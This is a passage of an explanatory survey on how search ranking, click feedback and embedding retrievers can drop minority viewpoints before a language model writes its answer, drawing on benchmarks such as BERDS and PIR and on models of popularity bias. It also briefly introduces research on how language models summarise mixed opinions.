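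According to the ruling, when a Gemini model needs web pages to support an answer, a system called FastSearch gives it a short ranked list. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality. It ranks pages with signals from RankEmbed, an embedding model that Google trains on human raters' scores and part of 70 days of search logs, including clicks. Clicks can therefore affect which pages a major RAG system uses to write its answers. Google does not train the base Gemini models on click data, because it decided that the benefit was not worth the cost.

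Learning from clicks need not harm obscure topics. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, testified that a later version of RankEmbed was particularly helpful for rare queries. His testimony is not evidence of how it treats rare opinions on common queries.

Other chatbots also depend on search rankings. According to one deposition, Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on how Bing orders its results. OpenAI has been building its own index, and a company witness admitted that when sources are less common, "we may not know that they even exist". MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported that Google asked an appeals court in October to overturn the verdict. Google's central argument concerns what antitrust law forbids, not how the ranking works.

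Links enter Google's ranking through PageRank, which the company's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published in 1998. Menczer, Fortunato and colleagues, in *Googlearchy or Googlocracy?*, a set of slides on search and web traffic, give the score of page i as

p(i) = α/N + (1 − α) · Σⱼ p(j) / L(j)

N is the number of pages, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and the sum runs over the pages that link to i. The score is the share of time a surfer would spend on page i if they jumped to a random page with probability α (often 0.15) and otherwise followed a random link.

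Suppose there are four pages, A, B, C and D. B, C and D each link only to A, and A links only to B. A then scores 0.48, B 0.45, and C and D 0.04 each. B has one incoming link and A has three, but B scores almost as high because its link comes from the best-connected page. The formula doesn't include the query or a page's argument, and it gives critical and approving links the same weight.

Google's current version of PageRank differs from this. One exhibit in the case describes it as a measure of a page's distance from a known good source, which is used in the page's quality score. The court found that Google builds its quality measures largely from data other than users' behaviour.

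### Citation counts and citation links

Google Scholar says it ranks articles by their full text, where they were published, who wrote them, and how often and how recently they have been cited, but it keeps the weights secret. In *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm* (2009), Beel and Gipp compared the citation counts and positions of about 1.36 million articles and concluded that citations were the heaviest factor, although they found no correlation for some queries. They thought Google Scholar was better suited to finding standard literature than articles by authors with views outside the mainstream. The study is old, and its correlations can't show whether citations themselves raise an article's position or much-cited articles are better matches. But it is one of the few ranking studies that connect a popularity signal to minority views in scholarship.

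*Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) describes how a feedback loop can form. Researchers tend to cite papers from the top of the search results, and the added citations give those papers more weight in later searches.

Embeddings can learn from citations without counting them. SPECTER, which Cohan, Feldman and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name, computes an embedding from a paper's title and abstract. Its training examples are triples: a paper q, a paper that q cites, and a paper that q does not cite. For each triple the training reduces

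loss = max(0, d(q, cited) − d(q, not cited) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the cited paper is closer than the uncited one by at least m. Some of the uncited papers are deliberately difficult examples, which the cited paper cites but q does not.

SPECTER needs no citation data after training, so it embeds a new paper in the same way as a classic one. Popularity could still affect the embeddings, because a famous paper appears as the cited paper in many training triples and is pulled towards many other papers. Citation habits may matter more than popularity for how viewpoints are represented. Training could place two schools of thought that ignore each other further apart than their wording implies, and it would draw opposed papers together when critics cite the work they attack.

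### What ordinary RAG embedders learn from

Developers usually train the embedders in RAG systems on relevance labels, not clicks. A label marks a particular passage as answering a particular query. One of the most widely used collections is MS MARCO, which Nguyen, Rosenberg and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2016. They took queries from Bing's logs, had Bing retrieve web pages for each one, and extracted about ten passages per query. Human annotators then wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. The version for training retrievers has 8.8 million passages, and most queries have only one passage marked as relevant.

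Bing's ranking therefore determined which passages the annotators could choose. If Bing ranked a dissenting page fiftieth, no annotator saw it, so it could not become a positive example. It could even become a negative example, because training moves a query's embedding towards the marked passage and away from others, some of which may answer the query equally well.

Popularity probably affects this embedder much less than it affects RankEmbed. The embedder gets only the text of a passage, with no link count or web address, and a person judged each marked passage useful. Any preference for popular sites would have to come from features of the text that correlate with popularity, such as a polished style or a familiar answer.

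Some embedders also learn from votes and citations. For E5, a family of embedders from Microsoft, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected training pairs that included questions with upvoted answers and papers with the papers they cite. Many embedders aren't trained on clicks, but past attention may still have played a part in their training.

### Correcting clicks for position

People mostly click on results near the top of the search page. *You are how (and where) you search?*, a web-tracking study of users in Germany and Switzerland, found that the top five results drew around 90% of clicks and that over 97% of search visits ended on the first page. A click therefore reflects a document's position as well as its quality.

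Suppose two pages about the hotel are equally relevant, and half of the people who see either page in the results click on it. Page A is near the top, where 60% of searchers see it. Page B is lower down, where 20% do. Over 1,000 searches:

clicks = searches × chance of being seen × chance of a click once seen

A: 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300

B: 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100

A ranker that sorts by clicks would keep A on top, and A's lead would grow from 200 clicks to 400 over the next 1,000 searches. If B had started on top, B would have the lead instead, so the click counts can't be used to tell which page is better.

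Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel set out the standard correction in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017). It weights each click by one divided by the chance that the user saw the document. A's clicks become 300 / 0.6 = 500 and B's become 100 / 0.2 = 500, the number each would have had if everyone had seen it. Engineers can estimate these chances by randomly swapping results for some users and comparing how often people click on the same page in different positions.

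The correction fails for documents that nobody sees, since they have no clicks to reweight. Färber and colleagues note that scholarly systems have far more papers than users, so many papers have no feedback at all. The correction is also unreliable for documents that people rarely see. If only 0.2% of searchers saw page B, the page would average one click per 1,000 searches, and its corrected score would still average 500. But about 37% of the time it would get no clicks and score zero, and two clicks would give it a score of 1,000.

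A wrong estimate of the chance that a result is seen causes a different error. If searchers see B 20% of the time but the engineers think it is 40%, B's score is 250, half of what it should be. People may also trust the top result because it is at the top. Färber and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which users looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more often. Dividing by the chance of being seen would not correct for that advantage.

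Even a perfect correction would not guarantee a minority view a place in the results. Suppose 60% of the people who see a page praising a hotel click on it, while 20% of those who see a page of complaints about it do. The corrected counts are 600 and 200 clicks per 1,000 viewers, and the complaints rank lower because fewer people want them. This ranking accurately reflects average demand and may involve no bias under the definition of popularity bias used here, even though someone choosing a hotel may need both pages.

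### Separating the cut from the ranking

As the hotel example showed, keeping only a few documents can drop a view even when the ranking is fair. If 20% of the documents contain a view, five documents drawn at random will miss it 33% of the time. If a biased ranking halves the view's share to 10%, the chance of missing it rises to 59%, so the ranking adds 26 percentage points to the 33 that come from the cut alone.

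| Documents passed on (k) | View missing at a 20% share | View missing at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 0.5% |

Finding the view missing from a third of five-document sets would not be evidence of a biased ranker. Passing on more documents makes complete absence rare in both columns, but the view still has only half its proper share in the right-hand column.

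The calculation assumes independent draws, but search results often repeat one another. If five documents contained only two independent accounts, a view with a 20% share would be missing 64% of the time. A fixed ranker also returns the same five documents whenever someone repeats a query, so a view can be missing every time someone asks a particular question. The percentages therefore describe an average over many questions.

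### Does search keep popular pages on top?

Cho and Roy argued in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (2004) that search engines make popular pages even more popular. They tracked links to pages on 154 websites for seven months. The most popular fifth of the pages gained about 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. That pattern could have arisen without search engines, so they also built a model of how a new page becomes known. In the model, each visitor who discovers the page may like it and link to it, which brings more visitors.

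In Cho and Roy's model, a page's visits are proportional to its popularity if people find pages by following links. If they use a search engine that puts popular pages first, visits are proportional to popularity raised to the power 9/4, so a page with a hundredth of a rival's popularity gets about one visit for every 32,000 the rival gets. Cho and Roy estimated that a good new page would take about 60 times as long to become popular when people use the search engine as when they follow links. Other researchers call this effect entrenchment.

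Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues tested this prediction in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006). In their slides, Menczer and colleagues, an overlapping team, put the share of pages with k incoming links at roughly k^−2.1, so a page's rank is proportional to about k^−1.1. Search logs showed that clicks fell with roughly the 1.6th power of rank. Together, these imply that traffic grows as about k^1.8, so a site with 100 times the links should get around 4,000 times the visits, compared with 100 times if people surfed from link to link. In the actual traffic data, the advantage was less than 100-fold.

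Fortunato and colleagues explained this by pointing out that people search for different things. In Cho and Roy's model, everyone sees the same ranking of the whole web, but a real query brings up only the pages that match it. A local blog about street noise might rank ten-millionth on the web and still come third for "noise near the station hotel", because only eight pages match. When Fortunato and colleagues added queries that matched widely varying numbers of pages, their model reproduced the traffic data.

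This result is reassuring about obscure topics and small sites, but much less so about minority opinions. A specific query helps the noise blog because it names the blog's subject. But when a traveller types "is the station hotel good?", the blog competes in a long list with every page that praises the hotel. Entrenchment could be mild across the web but severe within the results for one popular question, a case neither model covers.

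### When popularity helps quality

Ranking by popularity can also help people find good items, since other people's choices carry information. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, modelled the trade-off with 1,000 items whose quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1. At each step a user picked an item either by quality or by popularity. When choosing by popularity, the user picked the item at rank r with probability proportional to 1/r^c, so a higher c kept choices closer to the top. They ran each setting 100 times, with 100 million choices per run.

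The average quality of the chosen items was 0.67 when every choice followed quality and 0.5, no better than chance, when every choice followed popularity. Mixing the two helped only when c was close to 1, and the best mix had about 30% of choices following popularity. With a lower c, users explored so widely that choices by popularity only displaced choices by quality. With a higher c, items that were chosen early by chance stayed at the top of the list, and better ones could not rise.

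Web search seems closer to the harmful end. At c = 1, the top five of 1,000 items get about 31% of the choices made by popularity, and at c = 2 they get 89%, close to the 90% in the web-tracking study. The comparison is rough because many searchers want one particular site and click the first result for good reason. A RAG system's cutoff is more extreme than any value of c.

The model's definition of quality limits what it can show about minority views. All users have the same tastes, and an item's quality is the probability that they choose it when they cannot see how popular it is. A page that matters greatly to 10% of readers and not at all to the rest would count as low quality. Ciampaglia and colleagues therefore show when popularity tracks the crowd's preferences, but their model does not cover whether the crowd is right or whether a minority is worth hearing.

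### When a smaller class of sites gains traffic

When users have different tastes, ranking by popularity can favour the side with fewer documents. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, modelled a list that ranks items from two classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sites, by past clicks. Some users prefer one class, some prefer the other and some are indifferent. Moving an item up one place multiplies its chance of a click by a constant greater than 1.

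Suppose 3 of 20 sites dissent and 20 of 100 users look for them. Each dissenting site gets about seven clicks. The other 80 users spread their clicks over the remaining 17 sites, which get fewer than five each. The dissenting sites rise to the top of the ranking, where they also collect clicks from people who have no preference. If there were 17 dissenting sites, the same 20 users would give each of them little more than one click.

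Germano and colleagues proved a version of this for long runs in which only a few users have a preference. A small enough class ends up at the top with more than half of all clicks, and a large enough one ends up at the bottom with less than half. The proof depends on the odd assumption that, apart from the effect of rank, indifferent users are equally likely to click on either class, however many sites it has. With 3 dissenting sites out of 20, this makes an indifferent user almost six times as likely to choose a given dissenting site as a given site from the larger class. If indifferent users treated all 20 sites alike, the dissenting sites would start with an advantage only if the share of committed users who preferred them exceeded their share of the sites.

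The researchers also ran an experiment with 786 people, who each chose one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs. The dog pictures started at the bottom. In half of the conditions the order stayed fixed, and in the other half the most-clicked pictures moved up.

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Clicks on dogs, fixed order | Clicks on dogs, popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
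| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

With popularity ranking, dog pictures drew more clicks when there were 3 of them than when there were 17. They drew slightly fewer clicks with 3 pictures than with 8, probably because the group that saw 8 happened to include more dog lovers (64 of 99, against 56 of 101).

This is good evidence that the mechanism can work on people, but the dogs are a poor stand-in for a minority viewpoint. Although there were few dogs, 55% of participants called themselves dog people and only 30% cat people. In simulations, the effect persisted when seven times as many users preferred the other class. But the effect there is that a class's share of clicks falls as its number of items grows, which doesn't mean that an unpopular class gets more clicks than a popular one.

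An earlier model, in Germano and Sobbrio's *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018), produces a similar but limited "advantage of the fewer". Ranking cannot redirect all the traffic because some users stick to one kind of site. At either extreme of the parameter for users' preferences, the number of sites on each side generally doesn't affect how much traffic that side gets.

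The same mechanism could push a few false sites up the rankings as easily as a few good ones. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some "fake news" sites might increase the total traffic to the rest, because the same audience would concentrate on fewer sites. They suggest that rankers account for the number of items in each class, but a search engine would first have to label every page by viewpoint.

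### PageRank and minority groups

Link-based ranking can favour or penalise a minority, depending on who links to whom. In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (2022), Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues simulated networks with a majority and a minority group and ranked their members with PageRank. The minority's share of the top ranks fell below its share of the population when majority members linked mostly to one another, matched it when they linked without regard to group, and exceeded it when they preferred to link to the minority.

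A short calculation from the PageRank formula shows why. Let m be the minority's share of pages, a the fraction of links on minority pages that go to other minority pages, and b the fraction of links on majority pages that go to minority pages. If these fractions are the same for every page in a group, the minority's share S of the total score satisfies

S = αm + (1 − α) · [aS + b(1 − S)]

Suppose 20% of pages belong to the minority, a is 0.2 and α is 0.15. If 20% of majority pages' links also go to the minority, S is 20%. S falls to 13% if that share is 10% and rises to 26% if it is 30%. When b is 10%, minority pages can bring S back to 20% by keeping 60% of their links within the group.

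If the random jumps led only to trusted pages and none of those belonged to the minority, the 13% would fall to 9%. Google's use of distance from known good sources could have a similar effect on a view that trusted sites rarely link to. It could also keep out spam and fabrication, which is presumably why Google uses it.

The groups in such simulations usually represent kinds of people, such as women in a mostly male field. Links may form differently when the groups represent opinions. For example, articles that rebut a fringe claim often link to it, which raises b and gives the claim a higher score than its supporters' links alone would.

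### Where a language model breaks the loop

These models all describe people choosing from a list or pages linking to one another. A RAG system changes this process in ways that could weaken or strengthen the feedback loop. The language model receives all k retrieved documents, so their order may matter less to it than to a person. A user who is satisfied with the written answer may not click on anything, which would leave the ranker with fewer clicks to learn from. But if the retriever learns from an ordinary search engine's logs, as RankEmbed does, the loop can continue in that search engine and influence the AI answers.

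The related searches in query fan-out resemble the varied queries that softened entrenchment in the work of Fortunato and colleagues. These searches would help a minority view most if one of them named that view. A search for "station hotel complaints" will find the noise blog, but five rewordings of "is the station hotel good?" may all return the same praise. The simulations cannot predict which searches a deployed model will send, or how strongly its ranker weighs popularity against its many other signals.

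## Experiments on which viewpoints retrievers find

Measuring how often real retrievers drop a view requires tests on real documents, because a simulation contains only the biases its designers put into it. BERDS is the largest such test of opinions. Chen and Choi score retrievers on it with MRecall. A set of five passages normally passes only if it contains every listed view.

### Contested questions and the top five passages

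BERDS has 3,208 questions. Chen and Choi adapted 1,176 from Pew surveys of Americans and 1,032 from the debate site Kialo, and had GPT-4 write another 1,000 from pairs of opposing arguments. The questions include "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" and "Do you feel safer with a gun in your household?" Each question comes with short statements of the possible views, such as "Having a gun in the household increases my sense of safety" and its negation.

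Matching words can't show whether a passage contains a view, so a language model has to judge. GPT-4 agreed best with people, but using it for every test would be expensive. Chen and Choi therefore trained a smaller open model, Mistral-7B, on about 3,000 of GPT-4's judgments. It agreed with the human label on 87.6% of the 542 hand-labelled pairs, but always answering "no" would have scored 83%, because people found the view in only 17% of the pairs. The published rates imply that people had labelled "no" more than a third of the pairs that the model marked "yes". A second person did only slightly better than the model, scoring 66 to its 62 on F1, a measure that gives no credit for correct "no" answers.

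The retrievers searched three collections of 100-word passages: Wikipedia (22 million passages), a snapshot of the web called Sphere (906 million), and the pages that Google returned for each question (about 4,500 passages per question). BM25 matches words. DPR is an embedding retriever from 2020 trained on questions about Wikipedia, and Contriever is a slightly later one trained on a wider range of text. TART reranks Contriever's top 100 results, and NV-Embed-v2 led a public ranking of embedding models in October 2024.

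| Questions with every view in the top five | Wikipedia | Sphere | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8% | 25% | 22% |
| DPR | 6% | 4% | not reported |
| Contriever | 14% | 31% | 26% |
| TART | 15% | 36% | 28% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| *Top 100s of the other retrievers, pooled* | 63% | 89% | 81% |

Even the best combination covered every listed view on only 40% of the questions, although 67% of the passages that NV-Embed-v2 ranked in its top five on Sphere contained one of those views. If those passages had split evenly and at random between two sides, coverage would have been between 55% and 80%, depending on how they were spread over the questions. The lower actual figure means that the top passages tend to agree with one another.

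### Ranking or collection?

The missing views were in the collection, and the retrievers had often found them but ranked them too low. For 89% of the questions, the retrievers' top 100 passages from Sphere, taken together, contained every view, so someone picking by hand could have covered the views in five passages. Contriever's top 100 alone contained every view for 83% of questions, and on those it took an average of 18 passages to cover them all.

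The 89% figure is probably too high, because a pool can hold up to 300 different passages, which gives the judge many chances to detect a view that isn't there. But pools from Wikipedia were drawn in the same way and still lacked a view on 37% of questions, so these errors don't make every pool appear complete.

Wikipedia's figure is lower because of what the collection contains. Its articles are supposed to be neutral, and few argue that a gun makes a home safer or that it doesn't. Pooled coverage was 72% for the questions based on published arguments but 55% for the survey questions, many of which ask about attitudes that don't usually belong in an encyclopedia. A better ranker would help there too, but only with viewpoints that appear in the collection.

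A ranker can leave out a view without being biased against it. The pooled test shows that a view appears somewhere in the results, but not how common it is. If nine in ten relevant passages on Sphere took one side, an unbiased ranker could do as badly as NV-Embed-v2 just because only five passages are kept. BERDS can't distinguish that case from one in which both sides were equally common and the ranker preferred one of them.

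### The side that the question asserts

With every retriever Chen and Choi examined, when the top five passages held only one side, it was usually the side that answers "yes". For the question "Does an increase in choice lead to unhappiness and stress?", a retriever was more likely to return only passages that agree than only passages that disagree. Passages that make the claim share more of the question's words, which may explain the pattern. It may also be that more people write to assert such claims than to deny them, or that the judge recognizes denials less reliably.

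*Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents PIR, a benchmark built from six existing datasets, one of which pairs debatable claims with arguments for and against. When six retrievers searched for a claim without specifying a side, the relevant argument they returned supported the claim 58.5% of the time on average, ranging from 55.5% for DPR to 66% for Contriever. PIR has equal numbers of documents on each side, so supporters writing more can't explain the imbalance.

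This lean is real but fairly small. If each of five passages independently had a 58.5% chance of supporting the claim, the opposing side would be absent 7% of the time, compared with 3% for an even split. The gaps in BERDS would require a much stronger lean, or passages that resemble one another.

Some of the retrievers' biases in PIR have no obvious explanation. In searches for news on a topic, right-wing outlets supplied 38 to 44% of the relevant articles that five of the six retrievers found, although the collection was split equally among left, right and centre. The share was 67% for the sixth, but it rarely found relevant articles in this collection. When a query named a country, one retriever had about an 80% chance of finding the desired articles for Brazil or Colombia and about 20% for France or Guatemala, a gap that fame can't explain because France is well known.

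Changing the wording of a query can also change which side it finds. Chen and Choi replaced each question with a statement of one of the views and measured the lean of the results as

Δ = (p − n) / p

where p is the percentage of documents that support the claim and n the percentage that oppose it. On Wikipedia, Δ rose for every retriever when the query was the supporting statement and fell when it was the opposing one. They call this retriever sycophancy, after the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, although matching a query to similar text would produce it without any such tendency.

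*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in current embedders with more subtly worded questions. The test used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about the same aspect of the same story, one as a left-leaning reader might ask it and one as a right-leaning reader might. In one pair, the left-leaning question was whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning question was whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

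All six retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B and an OpenAI embedder, shifted their results towards the side of the person asking. The gap between the two sides' results was about 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −2 to +2. A gap of 0.02 amounts to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in about one of every eight lists of ten, which few readers would notice. The direction was the same for real questions from Reddit. But once Tang and colleagues accounted for partisan vocabulary, the Reddit gap was no longer distinguishable from zero for two of the embedders, so it may have come partly from the topics that each side asks about.

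The wording of queries may be one way popular opinion influences a retriever that has no popularity signal. If most users ask "why is the station hotel so good?", most of them will get praise. Minority views can be retrieved the same way, because anyone who already suspects a problem and asks about it will tend to find the complaints. People who have never heard of the problem are the least likely to find those complaints.

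In the same study, Tang and colleagues rewrote 4,999 patients' questions with features of African American Language and used them to search a collection of 112,165 doctors' replies. All six retrievers ranked the matching reply lower for the rewritten questions than for the originals. The rewriting introduced some unnatural phrases, which probably exaggerates the gap, but five of the retrievers also did significantly worse on real questions that a classifier associated with the dialect. This puts people who use the dialect at a disadvantage regardless of their views.

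### Asking for one side by name

Query fan-out can help a minority view by including a search for criticism, but only if the retriever follows such requests. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three embedders by giving them a claim with an instruction to find either arguments for it or arguments against it. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best, but 39.7% of the arguments it returned were about the right claim but took the wrong side. If a collection had equal numbers of arguments on both sides, an embedder that ignored the instruction would return the wrong side about half the time.

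The researchers then deleted words from the query one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the word that specified the side changed the similarity score by only 0.036 on average for arguments on the wrong side. Adding a reranker from the same family as the embedder left the error rate almost unchanged, at 38.5%.

An embedder that barely distinguishes which side an argument takes should not favour majority views over minority ones much, but it will also return plenty of praise in response to a query for criticism. The query "station hotel complaints" may work better than an abstract instruction because the word "complaints" could match words in the complaints themselves.

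### Famous names and familiar answers

The best-known evidence that retrievers favour what is popular is about topics. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, wrote simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" from facts about people, places and organisations. DPR found a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 49.7% of the questions, and BM25 did so for 72.0%. For questions about birthplaces, DPR's rate was 25% and BM25's was 75%.

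To test the role of fame, they sorted the subjects by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on the most common names but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was much less sensitive to rarity. This makes sense because BM25 matches words, and a rare name appears in few documents, whereas an embedding model has to represent a name it has hardly seen.

These results are now out of date as descriptions of particular retrievers. The researchers raised DPR's score on birthplace questions from 25% to 74% by training it on other questions of the same form. In the same year, *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) described an embedding retriever that learned to imitate a word matcher. Combined with DPR, it scored 74% on these questions, against BM25's 71%. Some entities are still hard to find, however. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that the positions of embeddings are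 enough to predict, before any search, which entities a retriever will tend to miss.

A bias against obscure topics is different from a bias against rare opinions. If a retriever can't find passages about a little-known hotel, it misses both the praise and the complaints. The two biases would coincide only where a view depends on an obscure name, such as that of a small party or a forgotten scholar.

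The sentence-pair tests by Avigad and colleagues, which linked a retriever's scores to the answers its underlying model predicts, come closer to comparing opinions because they keep the topic fixed and vary the answer. They also suggest that better models still have the problem. In pairs where the model predicted the standard answer, DPR ranked the sentence with that answer higher 63% of the time, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so 95% of the time. In a harder version, the predicted answer appeared in a sentence about something else. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, "Mukul Roy died in India" competed with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the irrelevant sentence higher in 65% of such pairs, and DPR did so in 37%. Each retriever was tested on its own selection of examples, so their results are only loosely comparable.

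The alternative answers in those pairs were usually false, so preferring the standard one may have done no harm. The bias is harder to justify on questions with several correct answers. Avigad and colleagues tested such questions on a natural collection of passages, and the retrievers tended to rank an answer among the model's five most likely guesses above correct answers that the model placed below twentieth. If the same bias applies to opinions, the reason for disliking a hotel that appeared most often in a model's training data would displace equally good reasons that rarely appeared there.

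### Short passages, matching words and copies

A retriever can also rank a view lower because of how its supporters write. Each test in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used 250 questions and pairs of passages that differed in a single respect. Retrievers scored a sentence higher on its own than with more text after it, and scored passages higher when the key sentence came first. They also favoured passages that spelled a name exactly as the query did and, to a lesser degree, passages that repeated the name.

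The effects are stronger in combination. The researchers had eight retrievers choose between a passage that contained the answer among unrelated sentences and a short one that repeated the name but lacked the answer. The retrievers chose the passage with the answer between 0.4% and 8% of the time. The passages were built to fool retrievers, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary searches. The results do show that a retriever could rank "Station Hotel: lovely stay at the Station Hotel" above a careful complaint that doesn't mention the noise until its fourth paragraph.

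Exact matching may matter most for politics, where opponents often use different words for the same thing. A search for "estate tax", the neutral term, is less likely to find an article that calls it a "death tax" throughout. Whether that hurts the less popular side depends on which side's words most searchers use.

The preference for early text seems to come largely from training data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes eight models trained on examples with the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end. Each model did best when the relevant text was in the same position as in its training examples. Developers could therefore change this bias without designing a new kind of retriever.

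When text is repeated across documents rather than within one, an embedding retriever gives the near-identical passages near-identical scores. If one favourable article ranks first and four sites have copied it, the copies can fill the rest of the top five. The side that is copied more therefore gains places even if the retriever has no preference for popular content. Copies are common enough to matter, since Chen and Choi discarded about a tenth of their passage-view pairs as near-duplicates when they gathered top-five results from two retrievers to test their judge.

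### Passages that lie close to many queries

Some passages turn up in the results for an unusually large number of queries. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) calls such items hubs and rarely retrieved items non-hubs. Hubs arise because an item near the centre of a cloud of embeddings is fairly close to everything, so it can rank above items at the edge even for queries to which it isn't especially relevant. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), researchers have found hubs in many kinds of data since 2010, including text embeddings.

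How heavily results concentrate on a few passages depends on the retriever's design. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, the Bing-based collection that many embedders learn from. With one way of condensing a passage into a single embedding, 97.45% of the passages never reached the top ten for any query, so about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 places. Some passages had to be left out because there were fewer places than passages, but random selection would have left out only about half. The paper includes this design as a bad example, and its own method spreads the results much more widely.

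A passage that answers many questions ought to appear often, so concentration is not always a fault. *T-Retrievability* (2025) raises this objection to the usual measure of concentration, a Gini coefficient for how often searches find each document, and proposes calculating it within topics instead. SPLADE, a learned word matcher, had the lowest inequality over the whole collection (0.39), but monoT5, a reranker, had the lowest within topics (0.28).

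Hubness measures count how often a passage appears, regardless of its viewpoint, so they can't show whether hubs favour the majority. Hubs might do so if a typical review sits nearer the centre than an eccentric one, but the passages at the centre could equally be bland ones that take no side.

### Machine-written text

If retrievers preferred text written by language models, people who do their own writing would become harder to find, whatever their views. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written ones of the same meaning. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five results from the human share, giving more weight to higher-ranked results. A score of −1 would mean that all the top results were machine-written, and +1 that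 all were human-written.

The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on almost every dataset. On Touché-2020, a collection of debate arguments and so the dataset closest to a test of opinions, their scores ranged from −0.17 to −0.25. A score of −0.2 corresponds to a 60/40 split in favour of machine-written text. General-purpose embedders, which many RAG systems use, differed in which text they favoured. On the same debate arguments, E5 scored −0.19 and M3E scored +0.24.

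Huang and colleagues trace the preference to the relevance labels in MS MARCO. Passages that annotators marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, meaning that a language model can predict their wording more easily. Machine-written text is also fluent, so a retriever that learns to favor fluency will favor it too. An experiment supports this account. Contriever scored +0.28 on MS MARCO before training on it and +0.01 afterwards. Fluency can't fully explain the preference, though, because its correlation with the retrievers' scores was tiny (about −0.03 to −0.02 between unpredictability and score).

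The effect on viewpoints depends on who uses language models to write. A company that answers a few angry reviews with polished text would benefit, but so would a small campaign group with no professional writers.

### Is the missing view the less popular one?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether the views that retrievers leave out are minority views. BERDS lists the views on each question without recording how many people hold them or how many passages express them. When a retriever leaves out the "no" side, "no" might be the opinion of 20% of the public or 80%. Pew's results could settle this for the survey questions, since they give the share of Americans who chose each answer, but BERDS doesn't include them.

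PIR and the news test by Tang and colleagues have the opposite limitation. Both use balanced collections, so any lean must come from the retriever. This is the right way to isolate a bias, but it leaves no minority view to study. A retriever could treat two equal sides almost evenly and still give a view found in 10% of the documents less than 10% of the top results, for example because copies and familiar phrasing give the larger side more chances to rank at the top.

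Two of the studies, both about facts rather than viewpoints, connect what retrievers miss with what is less well known. Sciavolino and colleagues show this for subjects, using links to measure fame. Avigad and colleagues show it for answers, if a model's expectations are a rough guide to how familiar an answer is.

Agrawal and colleagues came closest to measuring which opinions retrievers find. They compared the sentiment of 20 retrieved documents with that of the whole collection. With an ordinary embedding index, the Wasserstein distance was 8.9 for the sellers' forum and 15.3 for reviews of a Las Vegas hotel, on a scale from −30 to +30. If 60% of reviews were at +20 and 40% at −20, a random draw of 20 would differ from the whole by about 3.5 on average. If the real collections resemble this simple case, the retrieved sets seem more skewed than random draws would be.

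The distance of 15.3 doesn't show whether the retriever underrepresented or overrepresented unhappy guests. Some of the skew may also be what the user wanted. One of the query templates that Thakur and colleagues use to test their own method asks for "the biggest complaints" about a subject. Even if 60% of the population's opinions were positive, a retriever that returned 60% praise would not answer that query well.

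## Experiments on how language models summarise mixed evidence

Even when a retriever returns three positive hotel reviews and two complaints about noise, the traveller sees only what the language model writes from them. Researchers study this step by controlling which documents the model receives, then varying the model, the order of the documents or the number on each side. Some ask for a summary, which can include both views, while others require a yes or no answer, which forces the model to choose one side.

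### Summaries of 300 opinions

Some earlier work on fair summaries comes from online deliberation, where hundreds of people comment on a public question and someone has to summarise their comments. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each person would approve of a statement, and used it to steer another model towards statements with wide approval. A statement that most people approve of can still leave out a minority. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) combined language models with voting theory to choose a set of statements that represents the participants. Small and colleagues, who studied language models on the deliberation platform Polis in 2023, were among those who warned that summaries might favour majority views.

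*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a large test of that warning. The researchers wrote ten questions. Five had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open-ended, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion in their own words. Eighteen language models, from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 down to small open models, then summarised the opinions. The prompt asked for an overall summary and did not mention rare views.

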